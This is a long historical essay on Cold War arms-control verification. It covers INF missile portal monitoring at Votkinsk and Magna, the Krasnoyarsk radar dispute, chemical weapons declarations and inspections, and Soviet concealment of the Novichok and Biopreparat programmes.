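The Americans lived in a compound of about one hectare, about 50 metres from the main exit. As many as 23 of the thirty worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, and they included technicians, linguists and cooks. A few officers and officials from the inspection agency were in charge. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked there from 1991, told Harahan that every inspector, whatever their main job, worked 12-hour shifts watching the traffic.

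### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States made no missile that looked like a banned one, so the matching Soviet post at Magna, Utah, existed only for reciprocity. The plant there belonged to a private company, Hercules, which had stopped making Pershing II motors in 1987 but still used the site. Hercules also made motors for the long-range MX and Trident missiles in the same complex, so it had its own secrets to protect. The agency trained Hercules employees in security before the inspectors came, and the company put up two miles of double fence around the part of the complex that the treaty covered.

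The Soviet team arrived on 2 July 1988 but did not start work until the 5th, out of respect for the American Independence Day holiday. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the plant each week. The inspectors used a tape and a fixed rod to measure any cargo that might be as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The treaty also allowed them to install an X-ray machine, but they chose not to.

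The two posts constantly affected each other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American site commanders often flew there on their trips home to see for themselves. Harahan thinks that reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other kind of inspection. It probably also restrained both hosts, because each had thirty of its own people living under the other's rules.

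### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans finished installing CargoScan in January 1990 and thought the rules for using it were settled. In December 1989, the treaty's joint commission for resolving disputes, meeting in Geneva, had produced a detailed agreement on inspection procedures. In late February, however, Soviet officials at the plant objected to storing images on magnetic tape and to the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and they questioned the safety of the X-rays.

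Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, described the worries behind these objections in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015). The Soviet side did not know how such powerful X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel, or what design details the images would reveal. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and the December agreement authorised the machine.

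On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan. Soviet officials refused to move the railcar into the scanner because they had not accepted that the machine was ready. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a nearby building in the American compound, where it stayed under constant watch for eight days.

Both sides were under pressure not to give way. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents were citing the CargoScan delays as proof that the treaty could not be verified. The factory faced fines from the Defence Ministry for late deliveries. Its managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help pay.

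On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its rights and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The railcar then left without a scan, but the inspectors had good evidence about its missile. Two more missiles left the same day, and the Americans could measure those railcars only by hand, which gave them much weaker evidence.

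Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to Shevardnadze. According to The Moscow Times, Washington called the incident an "ambiguity", not a violation. The American arms control agency still included it in its next annual report to Congress on Soviet noncompliance, which Harahan cites.

Neither government suspended anything, and each sent a small delegation to Votkinsk. The two groups spent five days going through the machine's operation with the people who ran the gate, and they agreed on technical and operational changes. Harahan describes these only in general terms, saying that they addressed the Soviet concerns and left the machine able to do what the December agreement allowed. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning every missile.

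### Measuring one fact and no more

The Americans wanted to use CargoScan to determine whether the missile in a canister was an SS-20, and they needed to measure only one length to do that. An X-ray image can contain much more information, and analysts can search a recording for it at leisure, which is presumably why tape storage was on the Soviet list. Opening the canister caused less trouble, perhaps because inspectors with a flashlight could see only the outside of the missile and the treaty allowed only eight openings a year.

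The treaty's authors had limited other measurements in similar ways, as Richter describes:

- Inspectors could check a closed space only if it was big enough to hold a banned item. A missile base could keep its filing cabinets shut.
- They could ask for photographs, but the escorts operated the camera. It produced instant prints in duplicate, so each side knew exactly what the other had.
- Some SS-20 bases became SS-25 bases. There, inspectors could hold a radiation detector outside a canister, because a missile with three warheads gives a different reading from a missile with one.
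- Inspection reports contained facts and measurements. The governments decided afterwards whether those facts amounted to a breach.

The two sides first had to agree on a feature that distinguished the banned object from the permitted one. They also needed trustworthy reference figures, which the special teams had collected in the summer of 1988. The feature had to be hard to fake. Soviet engineers could in principle have built an SS-20 with a second stage 20 centimetres longer, but they would probably have wanted to flight-test it, and the treaty banned such tests. The host also had to be sure that the instrument did nothing beyond measuring that feature. Soviet officials had the right to approve CargoScan's technical documents and operating procedures before anyone switched it on, and the dispute of 1990 was largely about whether they had finished approving them.

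Missiles were fairly easy to inspect this way because they are large and rigid and come in a few standard sizes. The same approach would be much harder to use on something without an outward feature that reliably identifies it.

### Cost, findings and gaps

The early American estimate of $120 million a year covered inspections, escorts and the two permanent posts. The contract with Hughes was worth $1.8 million. The Soviet inspectors' apartments in Utah cost $1.6 million, which the Soviet government paid because the treaty charged housing to the inspecting side. The host country paid for the transport, food and medical care of short-term inspection teams. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment to the nearest large city to Votkinsk, where the temperature was almost 40 degrees below zero.

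The inspectors found mostly small discrepancies. In Arizona, Soviet inspectors noticed that some American training missiles differed from others and spent about an hour questioning their hosts. The hosts explained that crews used the different models for different kinds of training, and that one had a fuel bladder for practising refuelling. On another visit the inspectors found missile canisters 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. Richter concludes that the first inspections broadly confirmed the declared numbers and that both sides completed all the required destruction on time. This is good evidence about the declared missiles, but it doesn't show whether the Soviet Union would have cheated without inspectors, because the record would look the same whether it was honest or was deterred by the inspections.

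The inspections had considerable gaps, even apart from the treaty's exclusion of undeclared sites. Inspectors could see what came out of the Votkinsk plant but not what happened inside. Soviet allies in Eastern Europe also owned missiles of the same shorter-range types, but inspectors had no right to count them or watch their destruction because the treaty was between two states. In September 1991, the American arms control agency sent Congress a supplemental report on SS-23s in Eastern Europe.

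### The people at the gate

Many of the people involved later said that the work had built trust. George Connell, a Marine colonel who was one of the first two American commanders at Votkinsk, said in The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that he kept the greatest respect for the Soviet officers he had worked with, especially Medvedev. At least half a dozen marriages came out of the post. At a party in the American compound in June 1989, Medvedev said that two years earlier few people on earth would have imagined foreign specialists watching the gates of missile factories.

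This testimony comes from people who were proud of their work, some of it given at ceremonies and some decades later. Connell had also made a career at Raytheon, an American defence company, managing joint disarmament projects with Russia. Relations between the two countries were improving anyway in these years, so it is hard to say how much the inspections added.

Daily life at the posts was also more guarded than the memories suggest. Sanders wrote that the Americans had to request permission a full day ahead to leave their compound, that their hosts often refused, and that an escort always went with them. In Utah, Soviet inspectors gave talks to local clubs and went to sports events, but the Americans did not allow them to visit private homes.

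The change shows more clearly in how officials handled problems. At Magna the two team leaders met every week and settled minor matters themselves. Harder questions went to Geneva, and in 1990 a dispute that had reached both foreign ministers ended with engineers working through procedures at the factory. Officials on both sides had evidently learned to treat disputes over access as fixable. They remained as strict with each other as before. Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove him wrong.

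Two American newspaper columnists wrote that Soviet guards drew pistols on the inspectors during the standoff over the railcar. Lifflander, who was there, denies it. He says the guards carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone. He remembers that during the long wait in the inspection building, the guards put their weapons on the floor while people threw a foam football around, and the Americans kept asking for their scan.

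## The Krasnoyarsk radar, from guided visit to admitted violation

The Americans went to Votkinsk to measure something satellites could not see, but satellites had already supplied the main evidence about another closed site, near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. They showed a huge, half-built radar, and from 1983 the US government said that it violated the ABM Treaty because it was far inland and faced the wrong way. Soviet officials denied this for six years, during which they showed the building to three members of Congress, and then admitted that the Americans were right.

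### The rule and the radar

The ABM Treaty allowed each country one missile defence system, around its capital or at one missile field. A defence of the whole country would need large radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so the treaty restricted where they could be built. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Shultz telling Shevardnadze in 1988 that each side had advance warning of the other's radars.

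The radars in question were large phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. The same machine can follow satellites, warn of a missile attack or help direct a defence against one. The treaty had a different rule for each purpose, and Soviet engineers had tended to tilt the antennas differently for each:

| Purpose | Where the treaty allowed the radar | Antenna tilt on earlier Soviet radars |
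|---|---|---|
| Tracking satellites | Anywhere, facing any direction | 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees in combination |
| Warning of a missile attack | Only on the edge of the country, facing outward | 20 degrees |
| Directing a missile defence | Only in the permitted defence area or at test ranges | 25 degrees near Moscow |

Reagan set out these rules for Congress in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (1987). The angles come from *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret study by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the American office that analysed satellite photographs.

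The analysts had identified the radar in July 1983. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia. The transmitter was 37 metres high, and the receiver, 840 metres away, would probably reach 86 metres. Both antennas were tilted at 20 degrees. The analysts concluded that the radar was for early warning and would fill a gap in Soviet coverage. They thought construction had begun two to two and a half years before they found it, longer than the eighteen months Dewey gave. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night.

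If the analysts were right about its purpose, the radar's location made it illegal. In public, American officials often went further and warned that it could direct a nationwide missile defence. That charge was more alarming but weaker. According to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, many experts who opposed Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the radar broke the treaty, but its military use was a separate debate. A radar that an attacker could easily destroy would be poorly suited to directing a defence.

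### Why Moscow built it there

According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its early-warning network. The network did not cover the north-eastern approach. A legal radar for that sector would have had to stand at the far edge of the country, roughly 4,000 kilometres from the Krasnoyarsk site in the direction its antennas faced.

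In an internal report of June 1986, which Hoffman describes, the CIA worked out that the planners chose the inland site because it was close to transport and saved money. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that a legal site would have cost somewhat more, and concluded that the ABM Treaty had a low priority in Moscow. None of these accounts suggests that the planners chose the site for its value to a missile defence.

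The planners did need a legal excuse, and the exemption for tracking satellites offered one. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance station. The claim was partly true, because the radar would certainly have tracked satellites as well. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora in northern Russia and Gabala in Azerbaijan.

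Officials in Moscow knew that the space-tracking explanation was inadequate. Vitaly Katayev prepared reference papers for his superiors in the Central Committee's defence department. In a note dated 24 December 1986, he wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland (Katayev, 1986). He added that the Americans had heard the explanation many times and disputed it.

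Podvig thinks the gap mattered little. The only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike. On his account, Moscow had risked a treaty it valued for a radar it could do without.

### Four hours in September 1987

By 1987 people outside the intelligence agencies could see where the radar was. In April, Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photograph of it, issued by the Swedish company Space Media Network. The Los Angeles Times reported that the photograph appeared to confirm the American charge. In May the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 for a resolution declaring the radar a violation.

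Three Democratic members of that House, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visited the radar on 5 September at the invitation of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and senior officials. The trip grew out of the contacts with the NRDC that had put American seismologists in Kazakhstan. Velikhov, who had obtained permission for the visit, accompanied them. The group also included Cochran and another scientist, as well as four congressional aides, one of them an electronics expert.

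The visitors spent four hours at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. They saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter. They took about 1,000 photographs, made a videotape and carried home concrete samples. Hoffman writes that no one tried to interfere, though the newspaper describes their access as wide but not unlimited.

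The delegation found a shoddy building at least two years from completion. It had no reinforced concrete walls to protect it against a nuclear blast, so they thought it unlikely ever to serve a missile defence. Their hosts told them the radar was for tracking satellites. Back in Washington, they announced that it did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

The State Department disagreed the same day. Its spokesman, Charles Redman, said that the available information did not change the American conclusion and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. He warned against relying on a single visit when Moscow was seeking publicity before a meeting between Shultz and Shevardnadze, but he called the visit a small and welcome step towards openness.

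Soviet officials used the visit as publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site* reported that the news agency Tass said the visit gave "concrete confirmation" that Moscow intended to observe the treaty. Downey also had a cause to promote, since he led a group in the House that wanted a much lower limit on nuclear tests. He urged the administration to let Soviet experts into similar American installations.

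### What the visitors could establish

The delegation's photographs of thin walls were useful evidence about one American worry, that the radar was meant to direct a defence during a nuclear war. A radar built for that purpose ought to be able to survive for a while, and the photographs were better evidence on that point than satellite images of the roof. But an early-warning radar in the same place would have been just as illegal.

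The radar could have been legal only under the exemption for space tracking. A walk through the unfinished building was a poor way to check whether that exemption applied, because the same equipment could be used for both space tracking and early warning. The best clues to the radar's main purpose were the direction and tilt of its antennas and its resemblance to known early-warning radars, all of which American analysts had already seen from above.

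The words "at this time" are also hard to defend. The delegation presumably meant that an unfinished radar could not yet do anything forbidden. But the treaty restricted these radars because they took so long to build, and a country that objected only once a radar was working would lose the advance notice the rule was supposed to provide.

The visit evidently did not persuade Congress. On 16 September, eleven days later, the Senate repeated its call for the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar. Reagan reported in December that the delegation's observations "in no way change" the American assessment. Shultz later told Shevardnadze that the visit had confirmed what Washington already knew, that the Soviet Union was building a large phased-array radar there.

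A smaller dispute followed the same pattern. In March 1987 American intelligence saw parts of two missile-defence radars at an electronics plant in Gomel, Belarus. The parts had come from a test range, and the treaty forbade moving them to the plant. Moscow invited American experts, who looked at the equipment and the plans for its use. In 1988 Shevardnadze asked why the Soviet Union would have invited them if it had been breaking the treaty. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that the dispute was about the equipment's location, not its purpose.

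The Soviet government could easily have refused the Krasnoyarsk visit, so it was not an intrusive inspection in the sense used here, but it still exposed something embarrassing. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the tour was a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. That is speculation, but it fits the events of the next two years rather better than the Tass version does.

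### A freeze and a price

On 23 October 1987, seven weeks after the visit, Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop work on the radar for a year. Shultz answered that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling.

Inspectors could have helped verify this offer. The remaining work was indoors, so, as Reagan told Congress, it would be difficult to tell from outside whether construction had stopped. He reported that activity at the site was continuing. By August 1988 American officials had observed a slowdown, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* later dated the halt to October of that year, so construction may have wound down gradually. The United States did not want a freeze, so it did not ask for regular visits to check.

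Soviet officials were now deciding what to ask for in return for concessions on the radar. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a memorandum of 21 November 1987 from the Big Five, the commission that settled Soviet arms control positions. Its six signatories included Shevardnadze, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov and Chebrikov of the KGB. They proposed extending the freeze if the United States stopped work on a radar in Britain and agreed to talks on its own radars. As a last resort, they suggested, the Soviet Union could offer to dismantle the equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

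The second condition mattered more to Moscow, because it was relying on the treaty to hold back SDI. But its bargaining position was awkward, since it wanted Washington to promise to keep a treaty that the Soviet Union was itself breaking.

### Greenland and Fylingdales

The memorandum also repeated the main Soviet counter-charge. The United States had installed a large phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country's own territory.

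The Americans replied that they already had early-warning radars at both places when the treaty was signed, and that the treaty let them keep and modernise these. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, objected that none of the five old radars was a phased array. He argued that the United States was building new and far more powerful radars and calling this modernisation, and that such radars would have been legal at home but not abroad.

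Karpov had a reasonable legal argument, since replacing a radar with a different kind stretches the meaning of "modernise". The better defence of the American radars rests on the purpose of the rule. They were at long-established early-warning sites far from the United States, as Shultz pointed out, so they were poorly placed to direct a defence of American territory.

Shevardnadze proposed that Soviet experts visit Thule and offered to drop the complaint if they found no violation. Shultz declined, telling him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". Shultz had a point, even if the remark sounds high-handed. Soviet visitors would have found what both governments already knew was there, a modern radar at an old site, and the two governments would still have disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it. But the refusal weakened Washington's position somewhat, because Moscow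 could say that it had opened its disputed radar and the Americans had not opened theirs.

### The offers of 1988

The last-resort offer became public in July 1988. Karpov told reporters that Moscow would dismantle the radar "in a verifiable way" if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

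Washington refused to make concessions in return for the correction of a violation. After a review of the treaty in Geneva that August, the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that the United States could conclude no agreement on long-range weapons or space defences while the radar stood. American officials also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, would give the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

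The administration was divided over that threat. About twenty senators had written to argue against the radar. According to an internal paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, those who thought the grounds for a material breach were insufficient noted that Washington had known about the radar for four years, that there was some evidence work had stopped, and that Moscow had hinted it might take the radar down as part of a new treaty.

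In September Gorbachev went to Krasnoyarsk and offered to turn the station into an international centre for space research. Shultz asked Shevardnadze what this meant, and said the two sides could work it out if the Soviet Union planned to remove the radar and put something else in the buildings. If it planned to keep the radar and add scientific equipment, the problem would remain, because engineers could easily convert it back. Karpov suggested replacing the transmitter's antenna with a dish, which he said would end any possible use for early warning. Shevardnadze again invited American experts to come and see.

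In October the Soviet government went ahead and transferred the station to the Academy of Sciences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*. It also offered to destroy the disputed equipment from Gomel. The Americans welcomed the offer but called the transfer unsatisfactory. A West European ambassador in Moscow told the newspaper that the dispute had become a matter of saving face, with Washington determined to extract an admission that Moscow was equally determined not to make.

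### The admission

Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar before it admitted the violation. In September 1989, at a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station completely. On 23 October he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that the station, as big as an Egyptian pyramid, "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* quotes the speech at length.

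Shevardnadze claimed that the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth about the station, and implied that the military had misled it. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the Big Five memorandum two years earlier. The signatories did not quite call the radar illegal in the memorandum, and Shevardnadze may never have seen Katayev's note. But after discussing Krasnoyarsk, they wrote that "all other" American accusations were false, which suggests that they knew this one was different. The decisive fact, which Shevardnadze said the leaders had finally understood, was that the station was in the wrong place. This was not a military secret, since they could have learned it from the treaty and a map.

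Hoffman also treats the admission as a result of Velikhov's campaign for openness. The visit probably made the radar easier to abandon, since foreigners had photographed its bad concrete and it was now hard to defend as a vital asset. But eleven weeks after the visit the Big Five still wanted something in return for giving it up, and the public denials continued for two years. American pressure seems to have mattered more. The radar was blocking the treaty on long-range weapons and giving Washington an excuse to leave the ABM Treaty.

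Shevardnadze used much the same reasoning against critics, apparently in the military, who complained that he was neglecting Soviet interests. He said that dismantling the station would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, and give Moscow the moral right to demand a clear answer about the radars in Greenland and England. He told the deputies that they should have asked who decided to spend millions of rubles on the station, and that taking it down would cost more.

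## Chemical weapons opened to view, biological weapons kept secret

Shevardnadze and Baker signed a memorandum at Jackson Hole in September 1989 under which their countries would exchange data about chemical weapons and visit each other's plants and depots. At the same meeting, Shevardnadze promised to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Until April 1987 the Soviet government had denied having any chemical weapons. It never admitted that it also had a biological weapons programme, in breach of a 1972 treaty. The two programmes make a good comparison because the same ministers dealt with both.

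### Admitting to the chemical stockpile

In 1987 a government could legally own nerve gas but not anthrax bombs. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, also banned developing, producing and possessing biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Forty states in Geneva were still negotiating a similar ban on chemical weapons.

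The Soviet Union kept its chemical weapons stockpile secret even though it was legal. A booklet on the army's chemical troops that went to press in April 1987 did not mention chemical weapons (Fedorov 1994, *Chemical Weapons in Russia*). That same month, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons and was building plants to destroy its stocks. He gave no quantities, and the government published detailed figures only in 1990 and 1991.

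Soviet negotiators in Geneva had been giving ground on inspection since before Gorbachev took office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) lists what they accepted and when:

- February 1984: international inspectors continuously watching the destruction of stocks
- January 1986: on-site inspection of the elimination of weapons plants
- November 1986: on-site inspection within the civilian chemical industry
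- February 1987: immediate declaration of all stocks and their locations, which inspectors would check
- August 1987: challenge inspection at short notice, with no right of refusal

The United States had demanded the last of these since 1984. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some officials in Washington had championed such terms "in full confidence" that Moscow would refuse. American military and intelligence agencies now had to decide whether they could accept their own proposal. A few weeks later, Washington dropped a similar demand in the missile talks.

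Soviet negotiators had left suspect-site inspection out of their own draft missile treaty that spring, so this was an advance. It may also have been easier to accept, because the inspectors would work for an international body, a host could turn down individual inspectors, and nobody expected a finished treaty for at least a year. The two sides still disagreed over who could demand an inspection and whether the host should get 12 or 24 hours' warning.

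### The display at Shikhany

On the first weekend of October 1987, Soviet officers showed 110 foreign visitors around Shikhany, their largest chemical warfare centre, on the Volga about 900 kilometres from Moscow. The visitors came from 45 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets See New U.S. Chemical Arms as Threat*. They saw 19 types of munition, from missile warheads to hand grenades, and watched their hosts destroy a lethal agent. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) records that German units had trained with Soviet ones at the Shikhany test ground in the 1920s, although NZPA-AFP's *Display of Soviet chemical weapons* called the 1987 visitors the first foreigners to go there.

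General Anatoly Kuntsevich of the Defence Ministry told the visitors that they had seen every type of Soviet chemical weapon. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the chemical troops, repeated the claim in Moscow. Many visitors did not believe them. One Western officer compared the display to an archaeological museum, and the chief American negotiator thought the munitions were standard types from the 1950s and 1960s. Some bombs had fittings for British and American Second World War aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. A Pentagon official said that three or four delivery systems and some chemical agents were missing from the display.

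Western experts at the site named three missing agents: cyanide, phosgene and a nerve agent they called VR-55. Kuntsevich answered that the army had destroyed its cyanide weapons without announcing it and had no other types. The experts were right about phosgene, at least. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons* lists phosgene in the Russian stockpile, all of it already loaded into munitions.

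Outsiders were much less accurate about quantity. NZPA-AFP gave an estimate of 510,000 to 612,000 tonnes for the Soviet arsenal, but Russia later declared about 40,000. Differences in what was counted may explain part of the gap. Fedorov adds that over the decades the Soviet Union had made many times the declared amount and buried it at sites it never disclosed. But secrecy had also allowed very large estimates to circulate. Kuntsevich gave a related reason for the invitation, saying that other delegations in Geneva kept complaining that Moscow was hiding something and that this was holding up the treaty.

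The hosts chose what to display, so the visitors could not check whether anything was missing. But the visit led to a return visit in November, when Soviet specialists went to an American chemical weapons depot in Utah. Moscow had refused an invitation to the depot in 1983 because it did not want to reciprocate.

### The Wyoming memorandum and the 1990 agreement

The Wyoming memorandum, as the agreement of 23 September 1989 is known, was a trial run for the treaty under negotiation in Geneva, in two phases:

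| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| When | 1990 to February 1991 | January to December 1994 |
| Data | Total stocks, types of agent, and the locations of storage, production and destruction sites | Detailed inventories, and facilities for developing, making and storing the weapons |
| Access | Visits to military and civilian sites that the host chose | Five inspections by each side, at sites it chose from the other's declared list |

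In the first phase Moscow declared some 20 former production and filling plants. In the second, some of Russia's figures were incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent with its earlier ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Russia refused to let inspectors bring all their equipment. In 1993 the two sides had already cut the programme of inspections and dropped all inspections of undeclared sites. The fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes two of the five remaining inspections as challenge inspections and a third as a trial challenge. But inspectors could choose only from a list of declared sites, so these three were closer to the quota inspections of the INF Treaty.

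Bush and Gorbachev signed a more ambitious agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Each country would destroy its chemical weapons until it had no more than 5,000 tons, and the other's inspectors would check the destruction on site. The Soviet Union would have to destroy about seven-eighths of its stockpile.

The agreement never entered into force, despite intensive negotiations after the signing. *US Assistance to Russian Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Khripunov and Parshall, 1999) describes mutual suspicion in the bilateral dealings over chemical weapons and, in some cases, Soviet and then Russian reluctance to be open. Khripunov had been a Soviet diplomat and arms negotiator, so this criticism did not come only from Americans. The poor data of 1994 can't have helped, because Washington was using them to predict what Russia would declare under the 1990 agreement.

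Russia also had nowhere to destroy the weapons. The Soviet government had built, or nearly built, a large destruction plant at Chapayevsk, near the Volga, but abandoned it when local people protested. The detailed figures on the stockpile came out only after these protests. In 1993 the Russian government decided to destroy the weapons where it stored them, which it estimated would take seven plants. By January 1999 the United States had committed more than $139 million to help, and the methods for destroying nerve agents were still in development.

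By then the bilateral agreement had lost most of its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, required its members to destroy all their chemical weapons and kept the principle of challenge inspection that Moscow had accepted in 1987. It entered into force in April 1997, with a 2007 deadline for destroying the weapons. The commission that prepared for it in The Hague could draw on the trial inspections. The American agency that watched the gate at Votkinsk also led the 1994 inspections, which gave it some useful practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)*.

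### The undeclared nerve agents

Soviet chemists had meanwhile been working on a new family of nerve agents in a secret programme called Foliant. Fedorov dates the first agents to 1973–1976 and says the programme produced five promising ones. One of these, Novichok-5, suited binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until shortly before use. Binary weapons are safer to store, and their ingredients may be harder for inspectors to tell from ordinary industrial chemicals.

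The Soviet leadership issued a special decree on binary weapons on 6 October 1989, thirteen days after Shevardnadze signed the Wyoming memorandum. Two years earlier, Pikalov had told a press conference on Shikhany that American plans for binary weapons might "torpedo" the Geneva talks. By Fedorov's account, Pikalov had shared a state prize for Foliant in 1981, and Kuntsevich won a Lenin Prize for binary weapons in 1991. Both generals had vouched for the completeness of the display, and their work on these programs put them in a good position to know what it left out.

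Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist with more than 25 years in the programme, made the work public in October 1991. Vladimir Uglev and Fedorov, both scientists, backed him, though Fedorov's support counts for less because he had never worked on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed Mirzayanov in 1992 and again in 1993, then dropped the case after American protests. According to a Baltimore Sun report that Lowry (2018) reposted, scientists at the Moscow laboratory said they had never stopped looking for better nerve gases, even as Russia helped to present the new convention at the United Nations.

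None of this broke a treaty at the time. The draft convention would have obliged the Soviet Union to declare every laboratory that had developed chemical weapons since 1946, but it wasn't yet in force. Officials still treated the subject as a state secret well after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also prosecuted Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer, for talking about secret work from more than a decade earlier. He had fallen ill after volunteering to test a protective suit in 1982, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016).

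### Biopreparat

The biological programme was larger and better hidden. Zilinskas places the decision to build it between 1969 and 1971, just as President Nixon was ending the American one. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading biologists won support for genetic engineering by pointing to its military uses. American deception may also have contributed. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, describes how a double agent told Moscow after November 1969 that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Washington stopped the deception in mid-1971, before any country signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

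In 1973 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that researched, developed and made biological weapons under civilian cover. The armed forces kept separate institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, and Zilinskas warns that even its managers lacked the clearances to learn how the top leaders made decisions.

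Western governments strongly suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near the military institute at Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused Moscow of running an offensive programme in violation of the convention. In October 1987, the month of the Shikhany display, the Soviet government published a list of about twenty laboratories that could handle dangerous organisms, four of them military. Sverdlovsk was on the list, but none of the four military laboratories declared any work on anthrax.

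On 7 October 1989, a delegation from the US National Academy of Sciences (1989) visited a military medical institute in Leningrad during talks with Soviet scientists on controlling biological weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in the same city, defected to Britain at the end of that month and began to describe the whole Soviet biological weapons program.

### What the leaders knew

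Soviet officials understood at once that Pasechnik could expose them. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published translations of their papers from the next nine months. The papers survive in the files of Vitaly Katayev, who had noted in 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty.

In December 1989 senior officials agreed to go on blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, although the memorandum recording this contains a hint of a link to the military compound. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed saying that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. The next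 day Viktor Karpov withdrew the wording on the Foreign Ministry's behalf, and Katayev and another Central Committee official complained that he should never have circulated it.

The American and British ambassadors protested in private on 14 May. The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev and Shevardnadze an account of the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that officials were lying to each other and to Gorbachev as well as to foreigners. He is unsure how much Gorbachev had known before. Also on 15 May, Zaikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov and three others signed a note on the instructions for Baker's visit to Moscow that week, according to the CC CPSU's *On the directives for negotiations with the US Secretary of State* (1990). Many of the officials who knew about the weapons were therefore also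 running arms control.

On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in Zagorsk, home to a famous monastery and the army's virology institute. In the car Baker handed him a paper on what Washington knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it was true but would check. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, the day after they signed the chemical weapons agreement. Gorbachev flatly denied the allegations over several summits, according to The Spectator (1993).

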